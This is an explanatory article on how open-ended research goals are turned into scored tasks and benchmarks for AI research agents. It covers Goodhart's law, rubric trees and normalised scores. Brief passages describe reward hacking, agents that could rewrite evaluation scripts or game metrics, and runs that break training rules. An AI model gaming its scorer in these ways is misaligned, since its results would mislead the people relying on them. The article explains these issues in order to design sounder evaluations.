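# Turning open-ended scientific goals into checkable tasks for AI agents

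## What makes a research goal checkable?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research with tools such as code execution and literature search. Most consist of a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, connected to those tools. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, describes one system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, and an older one, The AI Scientist, whose papers cost roughly $15 each. The survey finds that agents do best on structured tasks with an external check, and that they generate plausible output faster than anyone can verify it.

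A goal such as "find a better battery electrolyte" includes no test for whether an agent has met it. Before developers can train an agent on the goal or use it to compare two agents, someone has to rewrite it as a task that a person or a program can score.

### The parts of a task specification

A task specification is the written definition of a checkable task, and it has six parts. The starting materials are the data, code and papers that the agent receives. The deliverable is what the agent must submit, such as a program, a file of predictions or a report. The permitted actions specify which tools it may use and which files it may change. The budget limits time, computing power, money and sometimes the number of attempts. The check is any procedure that determines whether, or how well, a submission meets the specification. A program that runs the check automatically is called a scorer.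 The scoring rule turns the outcome of the check into a result, for example by averaging over many problems or keeping only the best of several attempts.

Changing any of these parts can change what the score means. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests for research agents, gives two examples. In SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, experts have already divided the 65 test problems into 288 smaller ones. A high score therefore shows that an agent can carry out an expert's plan, but not whether it could have drawn up the plan. RE-Bench compares agents with human engineers at fixed time budgets, but its 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so nobody worked for 32 hours.

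Developers need scores to compare AI systems and to train them. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, lets them compare systems under the same conditions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers can wait a week for an expert to judge benchmark results, but training requires a rating for every attempt, which favours goals that a machine can score quickly and with little computation.

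### Kinds of check

The most mechanical checks are proof checkers, which verify every step of a formal proof, and program tests, which run submitted code and compare its output with the correct output. Both take few resources to run and return the same result each time. Most of the effort goes into writing the problems and tests, which requires specialists. A proof checker cannot establish that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and program tests cover only the cases their writer thought of.

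Another way to check an agent's work is to score its predictions or trained model on data it could not see. MLE-bench does this with 75 contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Someone has to collect the data and keep them secret, and each attempt can take a day of computing. The score doesn't show how the agent produced its submission, and it is only as relevant as the hidden data. For many of its contests, MLE-bench had to make new test sets from the old training data. Zhang and colleagues note that its medal thresholds are therefore not exactly those that human contestants faced.

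A third possibility is to compare the submission with a known answer. FIRE-Bench gives an agent the question behind a published finding, withholds the original code and conclusions, and counts how many of the published claims the agent recovers. Since the answer already exists, this takes fewer resources than new research, although the scorer must still decide whether two differently worded claims agree. The method can miss a correct result that isn't in the answer key. SPOT, a test of error-finding, uses 91 errors that authors had acknowledged in 83 manuscripts. Its scoring rule counts any other finding as a false alarm, but experts later identified a genuine unit error that wasn't on the list. An agent can also earn credit without analysing the evidence. On DiscoveryBench, a 2024 test of data analysis, the model Llama-3 scored 11.5 with no data at all and 12.1 when it could write code to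 analyse them. Models have improved greatly since, but the comparison still shows that the wording of the question revealed much of what the score rewarded.

When a task has no single answer, graders can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a person or a language model judges one by one. Experts must write the criteria, and someone must test the grader. A rubric misses merits and faults that its criteria don't cover, and a grader who reads only the final report may give credit for work that was never done. In AstaBench, a suite of research tasks, graders compare the report with the code and output files. In 16% of the assessments, the report appeared to satisfy a criterion, but the code or files contradicted the report.

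Experts can judge almost anything, including whether the question was worth asking. But expert judgment is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. One comparison in the same survey needed 16 evaluators to cover 108 scientific questions. An expert's preference for one answer is also weak evidence that its citations are correct, unless the expert checked them.

Checks that are easy to run are the most common in practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching with a correct answer, 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

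### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The difficulty of turning goals into tasks is older than language models. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked which problems the AI programs of his day could work on. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. A definite criterion exists for testing a solution, with a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
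3. It can represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
4. It can represent any knowledge it may acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves the outside world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Designing a house is an ill-structured problem in nearly every respect. The architect starts without a definite test of a good house, cannot list all the materials and shapes that might come up, and discovers some consequences, such as a leaking roof, only after construction. Proving a theorem in formal logic has a definite test because a proof checker can verify the result, but Simon argued that the solver may still need ideas from outside the original formulation, such as an analogy with another proof. He saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured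 problems (ISPs), and wrote that it is only a slight exaggeration to say there are "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers."

Simon's account of how architects cope applies closely to research agents. The architect splits the house into a floor plan, a structure, a heating system and so on, until each piece is a problem with a test. Each piece is then well structured, but the design as a whole remains ill structured. The pieces interact, so a late decision can undo a requirement that an earlier one had met. Simon granted that much of the effort goes into giving a problem its structure, though he rejected the view that all the real problem solving happens there. In a benchmark, whoever wrote the specification has already done that structuring, so the agent's score measures only the remaining work. It is harder to say whether anyone can do the same for a discovery, whose form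 is unknown beforehand.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and construct validity

Simon's paper also contains an early example of what researchers now call a proxy, a measurable quantity used for scoring in place of the goal people care about. A chess program cannot compute the best move, so it chooses the one that scores highest on an approximate evaluation of the position, and that move may still lose the game.

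Goodhart's law describes what happens when people push on a proxy. It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy, and its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) puts the idea into a one-line model:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. A candidate can have a high M because G is high or because ξ is high. Among ordinary candidates, M may track G closely enough to be useful. But selecting only the candidates with the highest M also selects for large discrepancies, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how these can become much larger than G as optimisation continues.

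The harm from optimising a metric M depends on how often it differs greatly from the goal G. If these discrepancies follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that huge errors are more common than huge successes, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. In the benign case, M stays informative and the expected goal rises to its maximum. In the weak form of the law, the correlation disappears, so further optimisation stops helping. In the strong form, the expected goal falls to its minimum.

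*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a measure of how much true reward is lost when a system is trained on a proxy reward. The measure is the final true reward minus the highest true reward reached as optimisation pressure increases. If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the result is −0.3; if it never falls, the result is zero. The best-known form of this problem in AI is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way that does not achieve what the task was meant to test.

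A score can mislead even when nobody optimises it, because it may not measure what its makers say it measures. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl set it out in 1955. Research ability, like personality and intelligence, cannot be measured directly. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity. They illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students take it without calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is poor evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers.

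One way to test construct validity is to compare how different tests rank the same models. Tests of the same ability should rank them similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Capability tests with the same label, such as "reasoning", often agreed no better than tests with different labels. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to measure social bias, correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A benchmark's name is therefore poor evidence of what it measures. A low correlation does not prove a test invalid, however, since two tests may define "reasoning" differently and both be sensible.

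### One goal written as three tasks

An electrolyte is the material, usually a liquid containing a dissolved salt, that carries ions between the two electrodes of a battery. A "better" electrolyte could be one that conducts well, lasts longer, works in the cold or does not catch fire. Even if a team settles on ionic conductivity, which is easy to measure, it can still write at least three different tasks.

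| Part | Predict conductivity | Reproduce a published result | Propose a mixture for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting materials | Measurements of known mixtures | The question and materials of a study, without its findings | Available salts and solvents, earlier measurements |
| Deliverable | A value for each hidden mixture | A value or a conclusion | A short list of untested mixtures |
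| Permitted actions | Training models, no access to hidden values | Calculations or experiments, no access to the paper | Modelling and literature search |
| Budget | Hours of computing | Hours of computing or laboratory time | A fixed number of laboratory tests |
| Check | Comparison with hidden measurements | Agreement within a stated tolerance | New measurements |
| Scoring rule | Average error | Pass or fail | Share of mixtures above a threshold |
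| Claim that success supports | The model predicts well for mixtures like the hidden ones | The agent can reach a result that people already have | These mixtures conduct well under the test conditions |

Data for the prediction task are plentiful. *Geometric Mixture Models for Electrolyte Conductivity Prediction* (2025) describes one collection, CALiSol, with 13,269 samples covering 38 solvents and 13 salts. The meaning of a test score depends heavily on which samples the team hides. Zohair, Sharma and colleagues at IBM trained a model on conductivities from the literature and tested it on a random tenth of the data, with a typical error of a factor of about 1.3 (*Chemical Foundation Model Guided Design of High Ionic Conductivity Electrolyte Formulations*, 2025). But a random split can put a mixture at one temperature in the training data and the same mixture at another temperature in the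 test. *Low-Temperature Transport in Li-Ion Battery EC/EMC/FEC Electrolytes* (2026) uses a stricter split that keeps whole compositions out of training, so a good score there is evidence about unfamiliar mixtures. That evidence is limited to simulated liquids, though, because the paper's conductivities come from computer simulation.

Reproducing a known result tests a longer chain of work. In *Unlocking the Chemical Space for Rechargeable Batteries*, Zhang, Mercado and colleagues (2026) validated a program for designing battery solvents, partly by showing that it rediscovered fluorinated and phosphorus-containing compounds. Rediscovery makes the method more credible but adds no new electrolyte. The known result can also be unreliable. *Understanding Interphases and Interfaces of Battery Materials at the Nanoscale* notes that laboratories have reported significantly different performance for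 certain solid electrolytes, even with identical materials. *Solid electrolytes for practical all-solid-state lithium batteries* traces such differences to grain size, moisture and pellet thickness, among other factors. If the tolerance is too tight, a competent agent can fail because its laboratory prepared the sample differently.

The IBM team then moved on to the laboratory task. From 100,000 computer-generated mixtures, the model picked out 3,351 with a predicted conductivity above 10 millisiemens per centimetre, roughly the level of an electrolyte in current use. The team measured 16 of the most promising. Seven reached the threshold and nine did not, despite the model's small error on hidden data. This was probably partly because the new mixtures lay outside the range of the training data, and partly because choosing the highest predictions favours those that are too high, as Goodhart's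 law would suggest. The model also underestimated some mixtures. The best one with the salt LiFSI measured 19.14 against a prediction of 10.52.

The baseline, the existing result against which a team measures improvement, needs the same scrutiny. Zohair and colleagues report a 172% gain for the salt LiDFOB, but their training data contained only two mixtures with it. For LiPF6, the industry standard, their best new mixture was about as good as the best in the literature.

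Conductivity is itself a proxy for a good battery. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery*, measured how many charging cycles a cell survived before it short-circuited or its excess voltage passed 0.5 volts. They had 720 candidate electrolytes and 32 test channels, and after three rounds of testing they found mixtures that tripled the average lifetime. This check is closer to the goal but far more expensive, and its results are noisy and shift abruptly when a single ingredient changes. The tripling applies to simplified cells with lithium metal on both sides, so the team had to run further tests in full batteries.

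### How strong a claim a score supports

In their survey of tests for research agents, Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations by the strongest claim that their design can support. They distinguish five levels:

1. Surface plausibility: the output looks like research.
2. Task correctness: it passes a defined check on defined inputs.
3. Process-grounded competence: someone has also checked, against criteria, how the agent worked and what it decided. Stored logs are not enough.
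4. Human- or utility-calibrated performance: the results relate to the judgments of a defined group of people, or to outcomes for them.
5. Scientific contribution: the work advances a field, with novelty, methods, results, interpretation and validation that meet the field's standards.

Most of the selected evaluations reach only the second level. AstaBench's end-to-end tasks reach the third because graders check research steps against code and files, and RE-Bench reaches the fourth because it compares agents with human experts. The fifth level remains future work. The selection leans towards computer science and leaves out autonomous laboratories, and the levels are not a validated scale.

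By these definitions, predicting hidden conductivities is a second-level task, and so is reproducing a published value unless someone also examines the steps. Even a laboratory measurement above 10 millisiemens per centimetre shows only that a mixture passed a defined test. Before calling the mixture a scientific contribution, chemists would also want to know whether it is new, works in a full battery and gives the same result in another laboratory.

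## How does a research goal become a number to improve?

Many research goals start from something that already works but could work better. For example, a model may forecast rain poorly, or a training program may take 45 minutes when its owners want it to take ten. A team can give the agent the existing system and a way to measure its performance, then ask the agent to improve the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that most recent work on automated AI research takes this form.

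### Building the task

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) contains seven such tasks, built from competitions at machine-learning conferences. One asks for a method that predicts rainfall from satellite data. The team began with the organisers' code, which includes a simple working model and the scripts to train and evaluate it. That model's result is the baseline. They left out competitions whose data or evaluation code was missing, because nobody could reproduce the results.

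Next they decided what the agent may edit. It can change only the files in the folder that holds the algorithm. The evaluation scripts are read-only because an agent that could rewrite them could give itself any result. Agents have also found subtler ways to game a metric.

The scorer is a single command that runs the agent's method and reports the competition's metric. The agent can use it repeatedly on development data but cannot see the hidden test files. The final score is the hidden-test result of the version that did best on the development data. Without the hidden test, an agent that tried fifty ideas could win with one that happened to suit the development data.

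Finally, the team limited each attempt to 5 hours and 50 steps, or 10 hours and 100 steps for rainfall, where the baseline takes longer to train. The rainfall method must also run within half an hour on a graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models) with 48 gigabytes of memory.

Within these limits the agent works in a loop. It proposes a change, runs the code and keeps the change if the score improves. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also lists the problems that may be limiting performance and gives each candidate solution a confidence between 0 and 1. To set a solution's priority for the next experiment, it divides that confidence by one plus the number of times it has already worked on the problem. A solution with confidence 0.8 to a problem it has tried three times therefore gets a priority of 0.2, behind a solution with confidence 0.5 to an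 untouched problem. The agent makes one change to the best version so far and measures the gain. If the gain falls short of a target set in advance, it restores the old version and lowers its confidence in that solution.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

Rainfall forecasts and image classifiers have different metrics, so their raw results cannot simply be averaged. A common solution is to measure how much of the distance between two known results the agent has covered:

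normalised score = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Suppose the baseline gets 60, the best human solution gets 70 and the agent gets 64. The normalised score is (64 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 0.4, so the agent has closed 40% of the gap. An agent that ended at 58 would score −0.2, and one that reached 73 would score 1.3.

MLRC-Bench uses this formula, multiplied by 100. When it launched in April 2025, the best agent averaged 9.3 across its seven tasks, but most of that came from a score of 43.1 on the rainfall task. Its average on the other six was 3.7. One very low score can also outweigh good results elsewhere. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best or tied for best on four of the seven tasks but averaged −5.2 because it scored −94.7 on "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Much stronger models have since replaced all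 of these models.

An agent's score depends as much on the choice of reference as on the agent's result. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) puts Kaggle contests on a scale from a do-nothing score to a perfect one. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the gold-medal threshold is only 0.10, because human preferences are hard to predict. In another contest, which uses data in tables, the threshold is 0.997. A score of 0.5 would be far above gold in the first contest but very poor in the second. Using the best human result as the reference avoids this problem, although the score then depends on how good those humans were.

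### Five benchmarks and where they stand

MLE-bench (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) has agents enter old Kaggle contests. RE-Bench gives them research-engineering problems that human experts have also attempted. MLS-Bench (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has them improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as its training objective. PostTrainBench (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has them carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. These four benchmarks and MLRC-Bench fill in the same parts of a task in very different ways.

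| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Main limit | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Contest description and data | 24 hours, one A10 GPU | Share of attempts that earn a medal |
| RE-Bench | A working solution to improve | Hours per attempt, the same for agents and humans | Position between a starting and a reference solution |
| MLRC-Bench | Baseline code with one editable folder | 5 or 10 hours per attempt | Share of the gap to the top human solution |
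| MLS-Bench | Code and at least three human methods | 20 actions, including 3 tests | Position relative to the worst and best human methods |
| PostTrainBench | A raw language model and no training code | 10 hours on one H100 GPU | Weighted average of seven test scores |

MLE-bench compares agents with the thousands of people who have already entered its 75 contests, so it needs no reference solution. An agent earns a bronze medal if it would have finished in the top 40% of a contest with fewer than 250 teams, or the top 10% of one with at least 1,000. At launch, the best system earned a medal in 16.9% of attempts. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 70.7% for Pro² Agent with the standard 24-hour limit and 76.0% with 48 hours.

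Comparisons between entries need care because some of the contests have flaws. In April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench* scored 77.8%, but it was flagged for "known leakage", meaning that its developers had noted that it used leaked test labels. The best entries without the flag scored 61.3%. In one contest, about requests for free pizza, a data field gives away the outcome, and OpenAI's notes recommend dropping it.

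Medals are also a coarse way to score. In a contest to identify cactuses in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent with 0.99996 gets no medal. The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two systems. On 17 tasks in *MLE-World* (2026), Base AIDE won gold twice as often as Fusion (11.8% against 5.9%), but Fusion submitted valid solutions more often, and its average position among the human contestants was 10.4 percentile points higher.

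For RE-Bench, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven problems, and how agents compared with them depended on the time allowed. Much of this kind of test is now too easy for newer models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the latest models already failed relatively few tasks in METR's suite of research and software problems, some of them from RE-Bench.

MLS-Bench has the strictest rules about what an agent may change. Its 140 tasks keep the evaluation code and shared training settings fixed, and many cap the size of the model, since a larger model can score higher without a better method. When Lyu and colleagues removed the cap in an experiment, some oversized submissions beat the best human method. To check that the rules did not block good ideas, the team rebuilt every human method using only the edits allowed to the agent, and revised any task in which a method fell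 short of its published performance.

The benchmark scores the worst human method 0 and the best 0.5, leaving room for higher scores. When a metric has a known maximum, scores follow a curve through these points. If the human methods achieve 60 and 70 and the maximum is 100, a result of x scores the square root of (x − 60) / 40. An agent at 64 gets 0.32, the best human method at 70 gets 0.5, and 80 would get 0.71. The agent must also succeed in several settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Lyu and colleagues combine the scores from these settings with a geometric mean, so a zero in any setting makes the score for the whole task zero.

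In May 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 out of 100, up from 28.1 on its first test of each task. The best human methods averaged 42.6. Their average is below 50 because the best method on one metric or setting is often not the best on another. Anthropic has since released stronger models. A 30-task version of the benchmark was in use in October 2026, but any score on it needs checking for overlap with training data. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), for example, some of the test tasks also supplied training data for the system's critic models.

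PostTrainBench leaves much more to the agent, which has to find its own data and write its own training program. Each run pairs one of four small models with one of seven tests, making 28 combinations. The agent can measure its progress on the test but may not train on the test questions. A language model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rule gets the score of the untrained model.

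At launch in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official versions from the models' developers. Its normalised score is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36. But the untrained models did badly partly because they ignored the required answer format. Without any training, the same models reached 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few examples in the prompt. With 18.1% as the baseline, the agent's normalised score falls to 0.15.

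Agents have improved quickly on this test. In August 2026, Clark reported in the AI newsletter *Import AI 468* that Locus, a system the startup Intology built on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%, compared with 34.1% for Opus 5 alone. With more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, far beyond the normal limit, Locus reached 51.6% and passed the human reference. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) gave separate results for three of the four models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5. The untrained version scored 4.5 and the official one 44.8, so the normalised score is 0.79.

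An agent could beat the reference score without having done everything the developers did, because the official version is a single model that has to handle all seven tests and many other tasks, while the agent trains a separate model for each test. This helps explain how, even at launch, an agent could raise the model Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

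### One attempt or the best of several

An agent that earns a medal once in eight attempts may be useful to someone who can afford eight attempts and recognise the best one. It is much less useful to someone who will run it once. Chan and colleagues measured both cases with a statistic called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has made n attempts at a contest and c of them succeeded, the estimate is:

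pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The benchmark's result is the average over all contests.

The best agent at MLE-bench's launch won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If each attempt had had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal in every contest, eight attempts would have won at least one about 77% of the time. The real gain was much smaller because the agent's chances differed greatly between contests, and more attempts don't help in contests it can't win.

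The same distinction applies to RE-Bench's human comparison, where the 32-hour result is the best of four eight-hour attempts. Suppose four engineers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The best-of-four result is 0.9, but an employer who hired one of them for a day should expect about 0.6. Neither figure shows what one engineer would achieve in 32 hours, because that engineer might build on what they learned in the first eight or spend the rest of the time stuck on a bad idea. The survey of research-agent tests by Zhang and colleagues recommends treating the number of attempts, and the method of selecting among them, as part of the result.

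Two recent MLE-bench figures show how easily different medal rates can be confused. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 contests, or 72.0%. That is slightly higher than Pro² Agent's 70.7%, but it counts only the best run at each contest, while the benchmark's usual medal rate counts every run.

### Search systems built on the same loop

If scoring is fast enough, a program can repeat the loop hundreds or thousands of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to propose changes, and scores the results automatically. The better programs become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can check a result like this without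 knowing how it was found.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a simpler version called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for about five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. In two days it tried around 700 changes. About 20 of them worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by around 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Most were small adjustments to settings. Some changed the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices, and such changes can improve a score by luck.

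In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with a similar goal, people compete to train a model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, 77 records brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.4. Humans made most of this improvement. They invented a training algorithm called Muon, which cut the time by 21% and has since been adopted by developers of much larger models. One record set with AI help used faster library calls to save about 1.2%, and another combined two GPU operations to save about 0.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, which joined after most of the easy savings had been found. Also in 2026, the company Prime Intellect had agents search through training configurations on a large scale, and Kirgis and colleagues list the result as exceeding its human baseline.

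Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to a problem in AI safety. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers usually score a method by how much of the gap it closes between the weak supervisor's performance and the level the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. This is the same normalised score as before. Several agents worked in parallel on better training methods and outperformed human researchers who had worked on the problem for a limited time.

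### What people decide before the agent starts

Kirgis and colleagues describe automatically scored tasks as objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. Two laboratories that run the same scorer on the same submission should get the same result, apart from random variation in training. All the experiments in MLS-Bench take about 705 hours on an H100, or roughly $2,000 at the rental prices Rank and colleagues give, which is modest by research standards. The 30-task version takes a seventh of that.

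Low cost also makes these tasks suitable for training. The system in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates post-training tasks in bulk, so that developers can collect agents' attempts and train models on them. The results can also be useful to scientists, whether or not the agent's work counts as research. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working programs. On most tasks, the leading model's program did better than the expert's in the hidden evaluation.

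The main objection is that a person has already chosen the question, the metric and the baseline. Someone decided that rainfall was worth predicting, that the critical success index was a fair measure of a forecast, and that the existing model could be improved. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent cannot learn to make such decisions by raising a score, or learn which evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach and start again.

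Human researchers also inherit questions and metrics from their fields, so improving a given number can be research. Muon, for example, came out of this kind of contest. But an experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that agents find other parts of a researcher's job harder. In five tasks on training language models, they let agents divide a fixed amount of computing between small trial runs and larger ones, as researchers do, instead of giving them a fixed set of full-sized tests. Only one of the five agents did better with this freedom, and most did worse. These were models from early 2026, and the tasks still came with a metric. A newer test, InnovationEval, asks agents to come up with a training method as good as a recent human invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that agents have not managed this in early results.

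## How do rubrics split a research project into gradable parts?

Some research goals cannot be measured by a single number. To replicate a machine-learning paper, for example, an agent has to write the code, run a series of experiments and get results that agree with the published ones. It may do only some of this well, and a rubric can give it credit for each part separately.

### The rubric tree

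*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives each paper with some clarifications from its authors, but it may not use the authors' code and never sees the rubric. It must submit its own code, with a script that reproduces the results. The benchmark then runs this script on a clean machine, so that graders can tell newly computed results from numbers the agent wrote into its files.

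The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top node requires the submission to reproduce the paper's core contributions. It branches into a node for each contribution, and those branch into more specific requirements. The team kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could judge each requirement in less than 15 minutes. Graders assess only these final requirements, the leaves of the tree, and mark each one pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

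Leaves come in three types. A code leaf passes if the source code appears to implement a step correctly. An execution leaf passes if the script ran that step. A result leaf passes if the output supports a particular finding, for example that removing one component of a method lowers its accuracy in every setting.

Each node also has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the other nodes under the same parent. The parent's score is the weighted average of the scores below it:

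parent score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose an experiment has three branches: code with weight 2, execution with weight 1 and matching results with weight 3. The code branch has five equally important leaves and the agent passes four, so it scores 0.8. The agent runs everything, so execution scores 1, but none of its results match, so that branch scores 0. The experiment's score is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 2.6 / 6, or 43%. If the paper has a second, equally important experiment that the agent never starts, the score for the whole paper is 22%.

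### What a score of 43% means

The agent in this example reproduced none of the paper's findings, but it earned most of the marks for writing and running code, which made up half the total. If the weights for writing code, running it and reproducing the findings had been 1, 1 and 8, the same work would have scored 18%. The score also doesn't measure effort, because PaperBench weights requirements by importance, and a minor requirement can take days.

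Starace and colleagues considered using only result leaves, since replication means matching the results. But an agent could then improve a great deal without any change in its score. Partial credit makes smaller improvements visible and shows where the work broke down, such as whether an agent wrote no code or wrote good code but didn't match the results.

Using only code leaves would be cheaper, but nobody can reliably tell whether code is correct without running it. The team still released a code-only version. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 43.4% on it and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and its results on the two were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48).

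Even people find full marks very hard to get. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by machine-learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. Across all 20 papers in the main test, the best agent averaged 21.0%. The agents tested are now long out of date.

### Newer rubric benchmarks

Later benchmarks apply the idea beyond machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, and agents have to use each field's own simulation software. In Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), agents repeat the analyses in 20 computational-biology papers, starting from the raw data. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) contains tasks collected from 173 scientists with experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma,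 Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can search the web and write a good report on a broad question.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Grader | Best average score | Tasks passed by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBenchX | 93 published experiments | 3,168 | Language model and programs | 59.1% (autumn 2026) | 14.0%, with a pass mark of 90% |
| BixBench3 | 20 biology papers | 138 output files | Program | 52.3% (November 2026) | No pass mark |
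| LifeSciBench | 750 life-science tasks | 19,020 | Automated grader | 57.6% (June 2026) | 36.1%, with a pass mark of 70% |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 report questions | 2,593 | Language model | Under 68% (November 2025) | No pass mark |

In PaperBenchX, the gap between the average score and the share of tasks passed is especially large. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 experiments. For 71 of the experiments, none of the ten agents managed a full reproduction. Wu and colleagues sort the criteria into modelling, execution and validation, where validation means showing that the output supports the paper's claim. The agents averaged about 62% on both modelling and execution, and 43% on validation. Even when an agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, it fully reproduced the experiment only 17% of the time.

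One PaperBenchX task, on an eight-element smartphone antenna, closely resembles the worked example above. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% on it. Its simulations ran and it matched several secondary results, but it missed the paper's central target for how little signal the antenna reflects. Scores also depend heavily on the field. The ten agents averaged 84% in computational materials science and 34% on radio-frequency filters, so a different mix of tasks would produce a very different overall score.

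Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) uses a program rather than a language model as its judge. The program compares the agent's output files, such as tables of gene activity, with those of the published study, and the score is the share that match. Later files build on earlier ones. Agents can make 56 files directly from the raw data, 44 need a second stage of analysis, and 38 need three or more stages. In the first round of tests, the average score fell from 0.30 for the first group to 0.24 for the last. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The top score on the leaderboard was 0.480 in August and 0.523, by Gemini 4 Argon, in the autumn.

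LifeSciBench gives a written answer points for each criterion it meets. In one task, the model receives gene-activity data from a slice of cervical tumour and has to identify the cell types and recommend one or two targeted therapies. Recognising which two groups of measurements come from the tumour earns 10 points, and so does noticing that there is no group of immune cells. The recommendations are worth 22 points, so an answer that earned every other point would reach the 70% pass mark without recommending a therapy.

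More often, models earn partial credit but still fail the task. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model and the best of the five tested, averaged at least half the points on 109 tasks that it passed less than a fifth of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) attributes such failures to a missed constraint, the wrong evidence, an incomplete calculation or reasoning that doesn't lead to a usable decision. GPT-Rosalind passed 28.1% of the tasks that required working with files or links, compared with 45.1% of the text-only tasks.

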